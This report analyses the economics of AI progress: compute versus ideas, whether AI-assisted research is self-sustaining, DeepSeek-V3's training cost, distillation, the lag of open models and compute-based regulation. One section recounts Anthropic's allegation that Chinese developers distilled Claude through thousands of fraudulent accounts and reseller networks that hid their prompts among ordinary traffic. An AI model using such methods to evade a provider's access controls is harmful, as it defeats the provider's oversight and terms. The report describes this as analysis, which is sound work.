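One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but ideas were scarce in a contest where experiments were almost free. A complete training run at record 78 uses eight chips for a minute and a half and costs about 52 cents at the rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour. The two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. At the same rental price, an experiment of 10^23 FLOP, the size of a late-stage test for a large model, would cost about $260,000, slightly more than METR's figure for all the human work in the contest. The contest is therefore weak evidence that more researchers could replace compute at a company where one test can cost as much as a year of a researcher's time.

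Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so an agent that spent $10,000 used more compute on experiments than either contributor had bought for all of their records. METR attributes the high share partly to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to the chips. At least in this test, AI thinking did not reduce the need for experiments.

### Is progress already sustaining itself?

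Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI is good enough at research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which developed from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so one more point takes around 15% more effective compute.

If the chips stay fixed, that 15% has to come from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. At that value, research effort must grow 15% for each 15% improvement in algorithms to keep progress from slowing. So progress sustains itself if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%.

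They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Staff whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about 9 times as productive.

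Cunningham and colleagues think the survey's figure of 4 is very likely too high. METR (2026) gives good reason to distrust such surveys. It reviewed a separate staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from people about AI's effect on their work.

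The 15% threshold depends on r, which depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the threshold for some of the estimates of that rate in the second section, still assuming that research effort grows threefold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed ability | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
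| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, 9% is roughly enough, and if it falls tenfold, 9% is more than enough. The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on using the lower, older estimate of threefold a year. But the higher estimates come from years when training compute was growing, and Davidson's correction for scale would reduce them somewhat. If the survey figure is too high, that would also support the conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining.

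Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the gain per point, using the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. Older estimates imply that one more point of ability is worth 15% to 30% more agents. If agents account for a share S of research spending, a point then raises research effort by 0.15 × S to 0.3 × S. Reaching the 15% needed for progress to sustain itself would require S to be at least a half, and at the lower end of the range agents would have to take up all research spending. Such progress would not be cheap, because agents would be the largest expense in the research budget.

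This method also casts doubt on the 9%, which would need a share of at least 29%. No company publishes its share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. But it is rising fast: they quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start.

Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a part that agents can improve and half on a part they can't. Agents can then at most halve the run's compute, however good they become. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which may need an expensive run to test.

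### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that over 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time in August.

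These are measures of how much work agents do, but progress also depends on the slowest part of the work. Anthropic's engineers each merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code has become the constraint, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and becomes 8 times faster, the project still takes 74% as long as before. Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = −1, the top row of the first table, where increasing one of two equally weighted inputs can at most double the speed.

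According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of chips or energy are unlikely to stall AI progress, because it sees no flattening so far.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, research labour would be 4.1 times what it was, and progress would be 1.8 times as fast with ρ = −0.4 or 2.0 times as fast with ρ = 0. Agent work isn't worth that much yet, since over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The effect of agents on the overall pace is therefore still too small to show which value of ρ is right.

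OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments, not fewer, while using agents. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew a great deal over that time, so agents may not be the only cause. It says compute is one of the limits on progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

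An incident that month shows the demand for spare chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute used by the affected reinforcement-learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models at once, and the extra use made up for about 85% of the drop.

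## How cheaply can a later developer reach the same ability?

OpenAI and Anthropic need so many experiments because nobody has yet worked out how to build their next models. A developer that only wants to match an existing model can use what others have learned, and sometimes that model's answers. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

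The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's training run in unusual detail. The run used 2,048 H800 chips and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days with all the chips running, so pre-training lasted a little under two months.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
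| Further training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. The post-training figure is tiny partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from one of its own R1 models. The table covers only V3's training, so it presumably leaves out the compute used for the R1 model.

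The chip-hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual formula, pre-training took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours requires about 35% utilisation, the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from general scaling formulas and concludes that V3 is consistent with known scaling laws. Amodei also accepts the figure, though he notes that outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of tokens.

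Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the same year, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to Josephson. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and would cost $62 million at the same $2 an hour. Meta says it trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens, almost the same amount of text as V3, with more than 16,000 chips. But Llama put every token through all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many as V3 used per token, and that design choice accounts for nearly the whole difference in chip-hours. DeepSeek's engineers also kept their chips about as busy as Meta's, even though the H800 has slower connections to other chips than the H100.

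#### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure how much that part contributes. If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

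Owning the chips costs much more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. It thinks DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about 10,000 of them H800s. Amodei puts the price of 50,000 such chips at about $1 billion. At SemiAnalysis's average price per chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 alone would have cost about $66 million, or 12 times the stated cost of the run.

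But the $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving users as well as training. V3's run took about 116,000 chip-days, less than 1% of what 50,000 chips provide in a year. The $5.576 million is a fair price for repeating the run on rented chips if the developer already knows exactly what to do.

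### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3's cost roughly fit the existing trend. In January 2025 he wrote that 9 to 12 months earlier Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's". If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He guessed that V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by as much as halving the compute would account for, so a cost up to 8 times lower would have been normal. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet actually cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3.

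Amodei runs a rival company and was arguing for export controls at the time, and his factor of 2 is a guess. However, a comparison that doesn't involve Anthropic gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 6.4 times less compute than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and gives V3 a score 7 points higher on its Capabilities Index. Ignoring the higher score, the compute needed for the same ability fell 2.8-fold a year. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, the extra 7 points are equivalent to another factor of 3, and the compute needed fell about fivefold a year. Both rates are well within the range of the estimates in the second section.

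DeepSeek V3 looks more exceptional when compared with Llama 3.1 because Meta had chosen an expensive design. The main novelty was that a Chinese company reached this point on the cost curve first. Patel and colleagues thought costs could easily fall another fivefold by the end of 2025.

### What a follower saves

Later developers save money partly by using published methods. Most of the methods in V3 came from other developers, and DeepSeek published its own additions for others to use. One of these additions helps spread work evenly in mixture-of-experts models. For each token, a small part of such a model scores groups of parameters, called experts, and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If the same experts keep being chosen, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers trained the model to spread tokens evenly, but pushing too hard for this makes the model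 worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing between them. After each training step, it lowers the number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

A competitor can copy that from a few lines of the technical report. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately, so publishing them also helps the developers that are already ahead.

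A follower can also save a lot just from knowing that something works. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it used about half as much compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which had broadly similar results, the following January. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

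This knowledge reduces the research a follower needs but doesn't eliminate it. In the invented search in the sixth section, a follower that knew from the start which two ideas would work could skip nearly all of the smaller tests, which make up 44% of the search. It would still need the big derisking run, because a method that works in someone else's model may fail in its own. Real followers still run experiments, which take most of the research compute at both MiniMax and Z.ai.

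When companies stop publishing, their methods spread mainly through people who change jobs. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. A later developer could in principle gain years of another company's results by paying a few salaries. But richer companies can hire too, and they pay more. According to Ho, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek has recruited only within China, so it probably learned less from hiring than from published papers.

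#### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation can be very cheap for the later developer. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or around 4 billion tokens, to fine-tune smaller models that other developers had trained. One pass through those tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $2,000 at 30% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. The table shows how several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored after this fine-tuning on AIME and MATH, two tests of competition mathematics.

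| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The $2,000 does not include the cost of R1, the original Qwen models or the compute R1 used to write the examples. The table also shows how much the saving depends on the test. The smallest model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% it would get by guessing.

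So a narrow ability can be hundreds of times cheaper to copy than to develop, but a broad one is harder to copy. Ho looks at cases where the student keeps around 95% of the teacher's performance across many tests. He concludes from thin evidence that distillation cuts costs by a factor of several, but doubts that it cuts them by a factor of ten. Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's own reinforcement learning, because a model that works through long tasks needs practice at them as well as good examples. The leading company can also always keep its best model to itself.

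### Anthropic's case against MiniMax

Users normally can't access a closed model's parameters, but they can collect its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

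Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of ordinary customers. MiniMax mostly collected examples of coding by agents and of tool use. Anthropic noticed this while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

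This account comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which also campaigns for export controls and uses the episode to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from the details attached to requests and the infrastructure behind them, and matched the timing to the company's public product plans, but it describes this evidence without reproducing it. The numbers also don't measure how much MiniMax's model improved.

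The material would probably have cost little. Ho assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens, which is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026. Even at 20 times that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.3 million, under 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. Ho agrees with the researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

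### How far behind are open models?

Most of the leading followers release open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so their progress is easy to track. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open model and finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

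Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and at about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap is closer to eight months. Closed companies may also hold back their strongest models, which would hide part of the gap.

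Compute estimates suggest that followers spend much less than leaders. A short lag alone wouldn't show this, because a follower could spend as much as the leader and finish later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much. Under the assumptions used for the $19 million run in the first section, the compute would cost about $11 million for Kimi K2.5 and $125 million for GPT-5.

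Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls only about threefold in six months, which is not enough to explain a factor of 11. Part of the gap may be error, since Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation is an obvious candidate, since Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic accused of it. The public benchmarks behind the index may also overstate Kimi's ability, and OpenAI may not have been trying to reach that score with as little compute as possible.

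### One gain, two effects

The access effect and the performance effect come from the same improvement, which is easiest to see in the formula that Pilz and colleagues use. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute and p the performance of the resulting model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. If either improves, a developer can get the same performance p for a smaller investment i (the access effect) or a higher p for the same i (the performance effect).

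Pilz and colleagues apply this to three kinds of developer: a company with a huge budget, one with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first none of them can afford a particular ability. As training becomes more efficient, the big company reaches it first, then the moderate one, and finally the individual. By then, the big company can afford abilities that neither of the others has. The order follows the size of the budget as long as everybody can use the same improvements.

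The leader's advantage disappears if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a larger budget has nothing left to gain, and everyone else can catch up. In other markets, a very small lead is worth a lot. A trading firm whose model is slightly better than its rivals' can take most of the profit, so the performance effect matters more than the access effect in that market.

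Pilz and colleagues point out that many people get access to an ability without training a model. They can pay to use a closed model or download an open one, and a thief can steal a closed model's parameters.

### From $500 million to $5 million

Suppose a company spends $500 million on the first training run to reach some level of ability. A second developer has a budget of B dollars. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year and the price of compute stays the same, the second developer has to wait

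t = log(500 million / B) / log(r)

years. The table gives the wait for two budgets and several of the rates from the second section.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with $50 million | Wait with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |

If chips also deliver 49% more operations per dollar each year, the $5 million run becomes possible after 3.1 years instead of 4.2, or after 1.7 years instead of 2.0.

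Meanwhile, the performance effect benefits the first company. By the time the ability costs $5 million, the company's $500 million buys 100 times as much effective compute as before. If it has also raised its budget 3.5-fold a year, in line with the growth in the cost of frontier models, it is spending $6.1 billion on its largest run after two years. The follower has reached the old level, but the first company's budget is now more than 1,200 times the follower's, up from 100 times.

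The most important assumption in this calculation is that somebody else pays for the research that improves training methods while the second developer waits. If the leading companies kept half of their improvements secret, a tenfold yearly gain for them would be only a 3.2-fold gain for everyone else, and the wait for the $5 million run would double from two years to four. A follower with a good teacher model might wait less than the table suggests, but somebody else would have paid to develop that model.

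The $5 million also covers only the final run, and total research compute would probably cost several times as much, as with V3. A later developer that copies most of the methods could spend less, but it would still need researchers, data and some tests of its own.

The rate might not stay constant either, because developers can't repeat some of the largest past savings. The higher rates in the table mostly come from benchmark scores, so they may overstate how quickly the whole range of a model's abilities gets cheaper to reach.

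### Rules with a fixed compute threshold

Governments can regulate AI models by the compute used to train them, for example by requiring safety tests for every run above a certain number of operations. Compute is easier to measure than ability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

A rule covering training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have applied to GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have missed DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, although both score higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 by 22 points. Josephson likewise warns that methods that work at small scale make it harder to choose a threshold, because models could gain important abilities below it.

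Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering the ability that initially took 10^25 FLOP, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or to 10^22 if it falls tenfold. Published estimates don't establish which rate is right. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers, including small ones. For distilled models, regulators would have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute.

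A fixed threshold is still useful because it keeps covering the developers that spend the most on compute, and Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous new abilities to appear first in those developers' models. It stops covering an ability once smaller developers can reproduce it, which may be only months later. They suggest using the time before then to build defences, such as fixing the software flaws that a weaker model could soon find. They warn that this may not work for biological weapons, because even a better model might not find a cure in time.
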